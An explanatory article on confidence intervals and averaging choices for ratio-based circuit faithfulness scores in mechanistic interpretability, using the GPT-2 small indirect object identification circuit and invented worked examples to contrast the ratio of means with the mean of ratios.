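# Confidence intervals for ratio-based faithfulness metrics in interpretability

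## What a faithfulness ratio measures and what a confidence interval says about it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Many studies of language models look for a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that the researchers claim performs a particular task. To test the claim, they disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour on the task remains. They usually report a faithfulness ratio, which is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, as a fraction or a percentage recovered. Both effects are averages over a limited set of test prompts, so another set would give a somewhat different ratio. A confidence interval is a range around the ratio that shows how uncertain it is because of this variation between sets of prompts.

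### How one circuit came to score 87%

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates the task with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

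A language model gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of the correct next token minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". It is positive when "Mary" is more probable than "John".

One ordinary run gives the full model's logit difference. The circuit's is harder to measure because its components depend on the outputs of the rest of the model, so researchers can't run it alone. They instead use ablation, which means running the whole model but replacing the activations (the numbers that components pass to one another) outside the circuit with values that no longer carry information about the input. These values can be zeros (zero ablation), averages over many prompts (mean ablation), or the activations from one other prompt (resample ablation).

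Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging activations over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats in these sentences, so they have no right answer. They averaged within each template, a sentence pattern filled with different names and words. The replacement activations therefore kept the sentence's grammar but lost the information about which name was repeated.

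The score then took three steps.

1. They ran the full model on prompts from 15 templates and averaged the logit difference. Over 100,000 prompts the average was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.
2. They ablated every attention head outside the circuit and averaged the logit difference again. (Attention heads are the components that move information from one position in the sentence to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and the circuit uses 26, at particular positions.) This average came out 0.46 lower, at 3.10.
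3. They compared the two. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 3.10/3.56, or 87%, of the full model's performance.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. The model's other large components, its MLP layers, kept running in both averages, so the 87% does not measure 26 heads working by themselves. The percentage is also a ratio of logit differences. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and one of 3.10 to about 22 to 1, so a comparison of odds would have given 63%. One reason to prefer logits, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), is that most effects of this kind of intervention add up linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold.

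The 2022 paper judged faithfulness by the gap between the two averages, |F(M) − F(C)|. The gap had to be small, "for some definition of small", as Niels and Iván put it in a LessWrong post. Dividing by the full model's average supplies a scale and lets researchers compare tasks measured in different units, which is why Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) normalised their scores across six tasks in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*.

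### Two forms of the ratio

For a single prompt, the faithfulness ratio is r = y/x, where x is the full-model effect and y is the circuit effect. Papers differ in what they count as an effect.

In the raw form, x is the full model's logit difference on the prompt and y is the logit difference after the ablation. Miller and colleagues write the ratio this way and call it the logit difference recovered.

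The other form subtracts a baseline from both parts:

r = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Computing the ratio requires two prompts: the clean prompt, which is the one under study, and the corrupted prompt, a near copy changed to remove or alter the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". Patching means copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on the other, and resample ablation is one case. In the formula, "clean", "corrupted" and "patched" stand for the logit difference in each of the three runs, always with the clean prompt's answer as the correct one. The variable x is clean minus corrupted, and y is patched minus corrupted.

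Hanna and colleagues corrupt an IOI prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". They then run the model on the clean prompt and feed corrupted activations through every connection outside the circuit. This set-up lets x and y share a single baseline. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note that the patched model and the full model give the same output on the corrupted prompt, because the replacement activations are identical to the ones they replace.

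The same formula is also used with a different experiment, so two papers that report it can have measured different things. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, starts from the corrupted run and copies clean activations into it, one layer and one token position at a time. A high score then shows that the restored activations were sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows whether the overwritten activations were necessary, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that the two directions are not symmetric.

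The score also depends on the baseline. With "Sally" in place of the second "John", the names "John" and "Mary" become about equally probable, so the corrupted logit difference is close to 0 and subtracting it from the averages of 3.56 and 3.10 leaves the score at about 87%. But some researchers corrupt the prompt so that the wrong name becomes the right one, as in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies the task to a model of another architecture. If the corrupted average were then −3.56, the same two averages would give (3.10 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56), or 94%. The score would be higher because the circuit would still fall short by 0.46, but the denominator would be 7.12 instead of about 3.56.

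Provided that x is positive, the values read as follows.

| Ratio | Raw form | With the baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | The circuit gives the wrong token the higher logit | The circuit's logit difference is below that of the corrupted run |
| 0% | The two tokens have equal logits | The circuit does no better than the corrupted run |
| 100% | The circuit matches the full model's logit difference | The same |
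| Above 100% | The circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's | The same |

The ratio r can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Scores above 100% are easy to produce because models contain components that work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name, and ablating such heads can raise the logit difference above the full model's. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit by ablating connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well over 100%, a sign that the choice of ablation strongly affects the result.

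A ratio of 120% is better than 100% if the goal is a circuit that performs well, but worse if the goal is a circuit that closely resembles the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, therefore keeps two scores, one that rewards high ratios and one that measures the distance from 1 in either direction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead clips the ratios, counting every ratio below 0 as 0 and every ratio above 1 as 1. Clipping makes the statistics easier but changes the quantity being measured. For example, two prompts with ratios of 0.7 and 1.3 average 1.0 before clipping and 0.85 after it.

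The table fails when x is negative, which in the raw form happens whenever the full model gets the prompt wrong (about 0.7% of prompts in the IOI data). On those prompts, a circuit scores above zero if it shares the full model's error and below zero if it gets the prompt right. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* divides by the absolute value of the denominator instead, so that a higher score always means a stronger preference for the correct name.

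### From a sample of prompts to a population

The claim about the IOI circuit concerns IOI sentences in general, or at least every sentence that the templates can produce, rather than the particular prompts in a test set. With 100 first names, 15 templates and two possible orders for the names, there are 297,000 combinations before the place and the object vary, so even 100,000 prompts are a sample.

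The estimand is the quantity a study is trying to learn, which here is the value the score would take over the whole population of prompts. The estimate is the value computed from the sample. Asiaee recommends writing down the estimand before measuring anything, as an average over a stated distribution of prompts and a stated distribution of interventions. This matters for a ratio because averaging first and then dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, targets a different number than dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging.

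*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task stays faithful on another. Because an estimate can differ from its estimand, the study doesn't count a lower score as a failure until it has calculated how much two estimates for the same circuit on the same variant can differ through resampling alone, with test sets of 200 prompts per variant.

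Finding the circuit also involves estimation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers choose a circuit's components by importance scores, which are averages over a finite dataset, so a new dataset can yield a different circuit. A confidence interval around a faithfulness ratio normally treats the circuit as fixed and covers only the uncertainty in that circuit's score.

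The basic measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples of prompts. For a plain average, it can be estimated from the one sample available in practice by dividing the standard deviation of the individual measurements by the square root of their number. If logit differences varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of 0.15, and an average over 10,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.015.

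The two averages in a ratio each have a standard error, but they are not independent, because every prompt supplies both an x and a y. A prompt with a large full-model effect will often have a large circuit effect as well. Covariance measures this tendency to move together. To calculate it, we multiply the difference between x and its average by the difference between y and its average for each prompt, add up the products, and divide by the number of prompts minus one.

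| Prompt | x | y | r = y/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.84 |

The averages are 3.5 and 3.0, their ratio is 0.86 and the covariance is 1.4. If a researcher had drawn only prompts 1 and 2, the averages would have been 2.5 and 2.1, and the ratio 0.84. With only prompts 3 and 4, they would have been 4.5 and 3.9, and the ratio 0.87. Both averages nearly double between the two samples, but the ratio barely moves because the errors in the numerator and the denominator largely cancel. Ignoring the pairing would mean allowing for combinations that cannot occur, such as 2.1 over 4.5, which is 0.47. Treating x and y as unrelated therefore makes the score look far less certain than it is when the covariance is positive, as it is here, and more certain than it is when the covariance is negative.

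A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a rule that, over many repeated samples, produces ranges containing the estimand 95% of the time. The 95% describes how often the rule succeeds, since any single interval either contains the estimand or doesn't.

The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, not how much individual prompts vary. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the prompts in the IOI data could span up to 50 percentage points of logit difference recovered. Adding prompts narrows the interval but not this spread, which reflects how unevenly the circuit works. The average can therefore be precise even when the circuit reproduces the model's behavior well on few individual prompts.

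If a score of 87% is reported without an interval, the reader can't tell whether it could as easily have been 80%. This matters when the score is compared with a threshold. Hanna and colleagues, for example, looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. A circuit that scores 87% with an interval from 86% to 88% meets that threshold, but if the interval runs from 80% to 94%, the data don't show whether it does.

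The width of a confidence interval depends on the method as well as the data. Asiaee measured clipped recovery on the IOI task for five sets of 3 to 13 heads, and the averages ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. With 2,000 samples, one method of building the interval gave a margin of about 0.070 on either side, while another gave about 0.005 from the same measurements. The lower bound on the 13-head set's true recovery is therefore 0.90 with the first method and 0.966 with the second.

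A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true value as often as it should. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If coverage is actually 80%, the interval is too narrow and overstates what the data show. If it is near 100%, the interval is wider than necessary. Researchers check coverage by simulating many samples from a case where they know the true value and counting how often the interval contains it. Asiaee did so with 500 runs for each of several sampling schemes. The wide intervals contained the true value every time, and the narrow ones did in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scheme. Both methods rely on scores staying within a fixed range, which is guaranteed for a faithfulness ratio only if it is clipped.

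## Averaging first or dividing first

For the four prompts in the table above, dividing the average circuit effect by the average full-model effect gives 86%, and so does averaging the four ratios in the last column. The two calculations agree because the four ratios are similar. On other data they can differ by a factor of three or more. Papers on circuits use both calculations.

The ratio of means is E[y]/E[x], where y is a prompt's circuit effect, x is its full-model effect, and E is the average over the population of prompts. The mean of ratios is E[y/x], the population average of each prompt's ratio. These are different estimands, so adding prompts won't make the two scores converge to the same value unless the population values happen to be equal.

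### Why the two scores differ

Since r = y/x, the circuit effect on every prompt is y = r·x. Substituting this into the ratio of means gives

E[y]/E[x] = E[r·x]/E[x] = E[(x/E[x])·r]

The ratio of means is therefore a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios, where each prompt's weight is its full-model effect divided by the average effect. A prompt with twice the average effect counts twice as much as it would in the mean of ratios, which weights every prompt equally.

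Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a new crown indicator*, derived the same result for citation analysis, where researchers face the same choice. Citation analysts compare research groups by dividing the citations a group's papers received by the number expected for papers in the same field. Dividing total citations by total expected citations gives more weight to papers from heavily cited fields.

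When the average full-model effect is positive, a prompt with negative x has a negative weight, so changing y on that prompt moves the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose x is −1 and a change to the circuit moves y from −1 to 0.5. The prompt's ratio falls from 1 to −0.5, which lowers the mean of ratios. But the total circuit effect rises by 1.5, which raises the ratio of means.

The exact gap between the two scores depends on the covariance of r and x. Over a whole population, this equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

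Cov(r, x) = E[r·x] − E[r]·E[x] = E[y] − E[r]·E[x]

Dividing by E[x] and rearranging gives

E[y/x] = E[y]/E[x] − Cov(y/x, x)/E[x]

If E[x] is positive, dividing first gives the higher score when the covariance is negative, meaning the circuit tends to recover a larger share on prompts where the full model's effect is small. It gives the lower score when the share tends to grow with the effect. The scores are equal if the ratio and the denominator are uncorrelated. In *A simulation study to check the accuracy of approximating averages of ratios*, van Zyl (2013) credits this last result to a 2012 paper by Egghe.

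A small constant offset is enough to produce a negative covariance. If y = 0.8x + 0.3, the ratio is 0.8 + 0.3/x, which is 90% when x is 3 and 180% when x is 0.3. In both cases, the circuit recovers 80% of each additional unit of logit difference. The extra 0.3 could arise, for example, because the replacement activations slightly favour the correct answer.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, advises researchers to use a ratio only if they can safely assume that the numerator is proportional to the denominator. Franz gives the example of cars, which use disproportionately more fuel on short trips, so comparing the miles per gallon of a car that makes short trips with those of a car that makes long ones is misleading. Plotting the numerator against the denominator would show whether a circuit has a similar offset (a nonzero intercept).

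### A worked example

The five prompts below are invented. On the first four, the model scores the correct answer well above the incorrect one, and the circuit recovers most of the effect. On the fifth, the model scores the two answers almost equally.

| Prompt | x | y | r = y/x | Weight in the ratio of means | Weight in the mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 28.5% | 20% |
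| 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.933 | 21.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.840 | 35.6% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.850 | 14.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12.000 | 0.4% | 20% |

The circuit effects add up to 12.8 and the full-model effects to 14.05, so the ratio of means is 91%. The five ratios add up to 15.5, so the mean of ratios is 310%. The median ratio is 87.5%.

Prompt 5 accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Without it, both averages would be 87%. Yet the circuit and the model differ less on prompt 5 (by 0.55) than on prompt 3 (by 0.8). The ratio on prompt 5 is large only because its denominator is small.

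The identity holds for these numbers. The averages of x, y and r are 2.81, 2.56 and 3.100. Since r·x equals y, the average of r·x is 2.56, while the product of the averages of r and x is 8.71. The covariance is therefore 2.56 − 8.71 = −6.15, dividing by five rather than four because we treat the five prompts as the whole population, not a sample. Dividing the covariance by 2.81 gives −2.19. Subtracting this from the ratio of means, 0.91, gives 0.91 + 2.19 = 3.10, the mean of ratios.

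The median estimates a third quantity, the ratio on a typical prompt, and needn't be close to either average in other data. The size of the largest ratio doesn't affect it, so it would still be 87.5% if prompt 5 had a ratio of 1 or 1,000 instead of 12. Clipping the ratios at 1, as Asiaee does, would give a fourth figure, 90%.

### What the order does to real scores

Wang and colleagues averaged first when they calculated a faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with a similar method and calculated the score in both orders. Dividing first gave substantially higher percentages for the same circuit and model.

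The covariance in their data must have been negative, by the identity, so the circuit tended to recover a larger share on prompts where the full model's logit difference was small. A few prompts could be responsible, since Miller and colleagues found several extreme outliers, with ratios in the tens of thousands of percent. In a set of 1,000 prompts, a single ratio of 20,000% adds about 20 percentage points to the mean. The increase could also come from a milder tendency across many prompts, and the two averages alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

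In some data, it hardly matters whether one averages or divides first. Van Zyl simulated the publications and citations of groups of 25 to 1,000 researchers and compared the two ways of averaging citations per publication. In one simulation with 1,000 researchers, averaging the ratios gave 8.56 and dividing the averages gave 8.55. Van Zyl concluded that researchers can use the ratio of averages when they have only totals. But the simulation drew the citations for each publication independently of the researcher's number of publications, so the ratio and the denominator were uncorrelated by design. The denominator was also a count of publications, which can't be a small fraction like 0.05. A logit difference can be that small, and it may be correlated with the ratio.

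The order matters even more when researchers use the score to choose a circuit. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as "5 + 8 = 16". Their faithfulness score is a mean of ratios. For each sentence template, they used 5,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts to rank the model's edges (the connections between its components) by estimated importance. They tested the top 100 edges as a circuit on another 1,000 pairs, then added 20 at a time until the score was between 99% and 101%. For all four models, circuits of 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total, reached this range.

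This window is narrow for a mean of ratios. With 1,000 pairs, changing one ratio from 1 to 21 moves the score by two percentage points, the full width of the window, so one pair could determine where the search stops. Bertolazzi and colleagues kept only pairs on which the model answered both prompts correctly. This filter makes negative denominators unlikely but still allows small positive ones. In a ratio of means, a pair with a very small denominator would have had almost no weight, and the search might have stopped at a different size.

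### The case for averaging first

Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means for scoring a circuit over many prompts. They call it the "inner expectation" form, because the averaging happens inside the fraction, and call the alternative the "outer expectation" form. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance between the ratio and 1, so a perfect score is 0. They give two arguments for using the ratio of means.

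One argument for the ratio of means is that it matches how algorithms discover circuits. These algorithms choose edges by averaging their importance scores over the prompts. When the scores are calculated from gradients, summing an edge's scores over the prompts is equivalent to scoring the edge once on the sum of the effects. The algorithm therefore looks for edges that explain the model's total effect. The ratio of means divides the circuit's total by the model's total, so it tests the circuit on the same quantity.

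Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm could be changed instead. If researchers divided each prompt's effect by the full-model effect before scoring the edges, discovery would correspond more closely to the mean of ratios. The argument therefore supports using the same weights for discovery and evaluation, but it doesn't favor a particular set of weights. It is also mainly about whether a test is fair to the algorithm. Someone who only wants to know how closely a circuit imitates the model doesn't need to weight the prompts as the algorithm did.

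The other argument is that errors on prompts with little effect should count for less. Suppose a circuit's logit difference falls short of the model's by 0.3 on each of two prompts, and the full-model effect is 3 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The circuit's unfaithfulness is 10% on the first and 100% on the second. The ratio of means counts the two shortfalls equally, whereas a few prompts with tiny effects can dominate the mean of ratios.

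Wu and colleagues support this with measurements on two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On prompts where the full model's effect was smaller, unfaithfulness tended to be worse, even though the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller. The very bad scores therefore came mostly from dividing by a small effect, rather than from the circuit missing something important.

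The same measurements weaken the main statistical case for dividing first. Franz shows that averaging ratios is justified if the denominators are well away from zero and the errors in the numerator grow in proportion to the denominator. A circuit that was typically off by 10% of the model's effect, however large or small that effect was, would meet the second condition. Each ratio would then measure the same number with equal precision, and the two estimands would coincide. But Wu and colleagues' results suggest that errors grow less than proportionally, which would make the ratios on small-effect prompts the least precise.

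Franz also simulated using the mean of ratios to estimate E[y]/E[x] when these conditions aren't met. The estimates were biased and varied much more than the ratio of means. Increasing the sample from 20 pairs of measurements to 500 made the confidence intervals accurate in fewer situations, because they became narrower around the wrong value. Discarding the most extreme ratios reduced the variability but not the bias. These are good reasons not to use the mean of ratios to estimate E[y]/E[x], but they don't rule out using it to estimate E[y/x], provided that the denominators stay far enough from zero for E[y/x] to exist.

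### When prompts with small effects matter

The ratio of means gives little weight to prompts with small effects, which is a mistake if those prompts have something in common. Suppose half the prompts come from a template on which the full-model effect is 5 and the circuit recovers 95% of it. The other half come from a template on which the effect is 0.5 and the circuit recovers 20%. The ratio of means is 88%, even though the circuit fails on half the prompts. The mean of ratios is 58%. This could easily happen, since Wu and colleagues found that models use different circuits for different templates.

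The weights can also change which of two circuits scores higher. Waltman and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical research groups that have equal numbers of papers in two subfields. The expected number of citations per paper is 10 in subfield X and 20 in subfield Y.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in subfield X | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Score in subfield Y | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Average of ratios | 1.50 | 1.70 |
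| Ratio of averages | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| Ratio of averages if all citation counts in Y are a quarter as large | 1.33 | 1.87 |

Averaging the ratios favours group B, while dividing the totals favours group A because it gives subfield Y twice as much weight as subfield X. In the last row, both the actual and the expected citations in subfield Y are divided by four. No score within a subfield changes, but dividing the totals now favours group B.

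The same arithmetic applies to two circuits tested on two templates, with full-model effects in place of expected citations. The last row also shows why pooling prompts from tasks with different units can mislead. Probability differences can't exceed 1, but logit differences are often several times larger, so a ratio of means over both kinds of task would mostly reflect the tasks measured in logits.

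This analysis led Waltman and colleagues to replace the best-known ratio of averages in their field, which their own institute had developed, with an average of ratios. They reasoned that dividing by expected citations is meant to remove differences between fields, so the fields shouldn't get different weights afterwards. *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre* (2010), a reply to other critics of the old indicator, defended it as a measure of a group's work as a whole. It also noted that the two versions agree within a single field, where every paper has the same expected count. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reported that averaging the ratios seemed to have become the preferred approach, but that some researchers still argued for the ratio of averages.

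The preference doesn't directly apply to circuits. An expected citation count is an average over all the papers in a field, so it is stable and rarely close to zero. The denominator for a circuit is the logit difference on one prompt, which can take almost any value, including values near zero. Reporting scores separately for each template helps, but it doesn't make the two versions agree as it does for citations, because full-model effects also vary within a template.

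### Errors that cancel

Errors on different prompts can also cancel out in the ratio of means, a weakness that neither of Wu and colleagues' arguments addresses. Suppose the full model's effect is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's effect is 6 on one and 2 on the other. Both total 8, so the ratio of means is 100%, even though the circuit is off by 50% on each prompt. Miller and colleagues warn that a circuit whose scores vary widely may be partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones.

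Dividing first doesn't stop errors from cancelling, since ratios of 150% and 50% also average 100%. The errors cancel unless each one is made positive before averaging. Wu and colleagues do this when they score single prompts. Their unfaithfulness score, |1 − r|, is 0.5 on both prompts, so it averages 0.5. But the version they recommend for many prompts takes the absolute value after adding up the effects, which gives 0.

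Their recommendation thus gives less weight to prompts with small effects, as their arguments support, but it also lets errors cancel, which those arguments don't justify. Adding up the absolute gaps |x − y| and dividing by the sum of the absolute full-model effects gives these prompts less weight without letting errors cancel. For the two prompts above, the result is 4/8, or 50%. The table applies all four combinations of these two changes to the five-prompt example, with 0% as a perfect score.

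| Distance from a perfect score | Do small-effect prompts count for less? | Do errors cancel? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the ratio of means from 1 | Yes | Yes | 9% |
| Sum of absolute gaps divided by sum of absolute full-model effects | Yes | No | 17% |
| Distance of the mean of ratios from 1 | No | Yes | 210% |
| Mean of the distances of the ratios from 1 | No | No | 230% |

The circuit falls short by a total of 1.8 on the first four prompts and overshoots by 0.55 on the fifth. In the ratio of means, the overshoot cancels almost a third of the shortfall, so including prompt 5 raises the score from 87% to 91%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids both problems by averaging the absolute or squared gap on each prompt without dividing by anything.

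### Which question each score answers

The ratio of means measures how much of the model's total effect over a set of prompts the circuit reproduces, so it suits a claim such as "this circuit accounts for most of the logit difference on IOI". The mean of ratios takes the share of the effect reproduced on each prompt and averages these shares. It suits a claim meant to hold equally for every prompt, including those on which the model has only a weak preference.

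Waltman and colleagues give an everyday example where only one of these makes sense. To find the gross national product per person in the European Union, one divides the total product by the total population. Averaging the member states' per-person figures would count a small country as much as a large one, so it would instead measure how productive the average member state is per person.

For circuits, the mean of ratios can be correct but uninformative. In the five-prompt example, the mean is 310%, but the circuit recovers between 84% and 93% on four prompts and 1,200% on the other, so no prompt is close to the mean. A researcher interested in typical prompts would learn more from the median and the spread of the ratios.

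Converting a score from one version to the other also requires the covariance, which must be computed from the effects on individual prompts. The 87% for the IOI circuit is a ratio of means, and the 99% to 101% for the arithmetic circuits is a mean of ratios. The gap between these figures therefore would not be evidence that the arithmetic circuits are more faithful, even if the models, tasks and ablations had been the same.

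## What happens when the full model's effect is small

A faithfulness score divides by the full model's effect, x, so it becomes unstable when x is close to zero. A single prompt with x close to zero distorts the mean of ratios. The ratio of means also becomes unreliable when the average of x over all prompts is close to zero relative to its standard error.

Either problem can occur without the other. In the five-prompt example above, one prompt had an x of 0.05, but the average was 2.81, so only the mean of ratios suffered. These four invented prompts show the reverse:

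| Prompt | x | y | r = y/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −2.9 | −2.5 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −3.0 | −2.4 | 0.80 |

The mean of ratios is a sensible 87%, but the ratio of means is 300%, because x averages only 0.05 and y averages 0.15. This can happen with the raw form of the score when a model always favours the same one of two answers, regardless of which is correct. Subtracting the corrupted baseline removes this constant preference, because the preference affects the clean and corrupted runs equally.

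### Why the mean of ratios may not exist

If y is not zero, the magnitude of y/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. When y is 0.6, the ratio is 12 at x = 0.05 and 60 at x = 0.01. Lowering x by 0.1, from 0.05 to −0.05, changes the ratio from 12 to −12, but the same change would hardly matter if x were 3.

Such prompts are rare, but their ratios are large enough to offset their rarity. In Wang and colleagues' IOI data, the average logit difference was 3.56, and 0.7% of prompts had a negative one. A normal distribution with these two properties has a standard deviation of about 1.45, and x would be within 0.05 of zero on about 1 prompt in 740. Among 100,000 prompts, about 135 would fall in that range, and 13 or 14 would be within 0.005 of zero. If y were 0.5 on those last prompts, each would score above 10,000% or below −10,000%.

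Prompts where x is between 0.0005 and 0.005 are a tenth as common as those where it is between 0.005 and 0.05, but their ratios are ten times as large, so both groups add the same amount to the average size of the ratios. Each range ten times smaller adds the same amount again, so the total is infinite. Since the ratios are positive on one side of x = 0 and negative on the other, their mean is one infinity minus another, which is undefined.

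Franz states the general result that if the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has neither a mean nor a variance. The exception is when the numerator shrinks to zero along with the denominator. For example, if y were exactly 0.8x on every prompt, every ratio would be 0.8.

Templates generate a finite number of prompts, so the population mean does exist unless x is exactly zero on one of them. But a few prompts would largely determine it, and a sample would probably miss them. Collecting more data doesn't solve this. Suppose again that y is about 0.5 when x is near zero. One prompt then moves the mean of n ratios by at least 20 percentage points if its x is within 2.5/n of zero. In the normal distribution above, the chance of drawing at least one such prompt is about 6.5%, whether n is 1,000 or 100,000. In a larger sample, x must be closer to zero to move the mean that far,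 but there are proportionally more chances to draw such a prompt.

The worst case is a model with no overall preference for the correct answer. If x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has much heavier tails. When x and y have equal standard deviations, half of the ratios lie between −1 and 1, but about 6% are below −10 or above 10.

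Averaging doesn't reduce random error for Cauchy values as it does for most kinds of data. The average of any number of independent Cauchy values follows the same distribution as a single value, so a mean over 10,000 prompts would be no more informative than the ratio on one prompt. Correlation between x and y doesn't change this. If y = βx + e, where e is independent of x, then y/x = β + e/x. The ratios are centred on β instead of zero, but e/x still follows a Cauchy distribution.

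### When the average effect is small

The ratio of means avoids most of these difficulties because it averages x before dividing. The standard deviation of x is 1.45, so the average over 100 IOI prompts has a standard error of 0.145. The true average of 3.56 is about 25 standard errors from zero, so a sample average near zero is practically impossible. Franz notes that, in theory, a ratio of two normally distributed averages still has no mean or variance. Statisticians instead calculate "pseudo" values of the mean and variance that exclude denominators close to zero, which works well when such denominators almost never occur.

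Suppose a weaker behaviour has a true average effect of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.15, so about one sample in eleven would have a negative average, and others would have averages barely above zero. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.015, and such averages would almost never occur. Whether an average effect is too small therefore depends partly on the number of prompts.

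*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that marks a faithfulness score as invalid if the denominator is smaller than a set value or has the wrong sign. The library can also check a dataset before the search for a circuit begins, for example whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether the logit difference is strong enough. These checks catch the worst cases, but a fixed threshold can miss an average effect that looks large enough but rests on too few prompts. Comparing the average effect with its standard error would catch those cases too.

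Even when the denominator is well away from zero, the ratio of means has a small bias, meaning that its average over many samples differs from the true value. This happens because underestimating the denominator raises the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the average of y is 3 and the true average of x is also 3, the ratio should be 1. A sample average of 2.5 for x gives 1.20 and one of 3.5 gives 0.86, which average 1.029. With four times as many prompts, typical errors in the average of x are half as large. The ratios are then 1.091 and 0.923, which average 1.007, so the bias is about a quarter of its earlier size.

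A second-order approximation, which includes the curvature of y/x as well as its slope, gives the bias for n prompts:

bias ≈ (R·Var(x) − Cov(x, y)) / (n·E[x]²)

Here R is the true ratio of means, Var(x) is the variance of x (the square of its standard deviation), and Cov(x, y) is the covariance. If the circuit effect follows a straight line, y = βx + α, this simplifies to

bias ≈ (α/E[x]) · Var(x) / (n·E[x]²)

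The bias therefore disappears when α is zero, meaning that the circuit effect is proportional to the full-model effect. With n prompts, the bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error as 1/√n, so bias makes up less of the total error as the sample grows.

For the line y = 0.8x + 0.3 and IOI-like values of x, the bias with 100 prompts is about 0.01 percentage points. If the average effect is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the bias is about 8 points with 1,000 prompts and 0.8 points with 10,000. Statisticians have proposed corrections, but Franz reports that in practice they do little better than the plain ratio.

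The bias that Franz found when using the mean of ratios to estimate E[y]/E[x] doesn't shrink in this way. The estimate was usually too high when the denominator's standard deviation was well below its mean, and too low when it was well above the mean. In the second case, many denominators are negative, so their ratios have the wrong sign and pull the average down.

### Extreme scores on real prompts

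Miller and colleagues found IOI outliers with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which only a tiny denominator can explain. If the full model's effect x is a typical 3.56 logits, a score of 20,000% would require a circuit effect of 712 logits. If x were 0.0025, a circuit effect of 0.5 would be enough.

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of such scores. A circuit found by averaging over many prompts might suit some of them badly, so they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Their main example is subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. In one template, the clean prompt has a plural subject (such as "The teachers from the cities") and the corrupted prompt has a singular one. The effect is the change in the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

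Each circuit had a target size of 826 edges, less than 3% of the total. Most reproduced the model's behaviour closely, but one had an unfaithfulness, |1 − r|, of about 20 on the very prompt it had been fitted to, so the ratio r was about 21 or −19.

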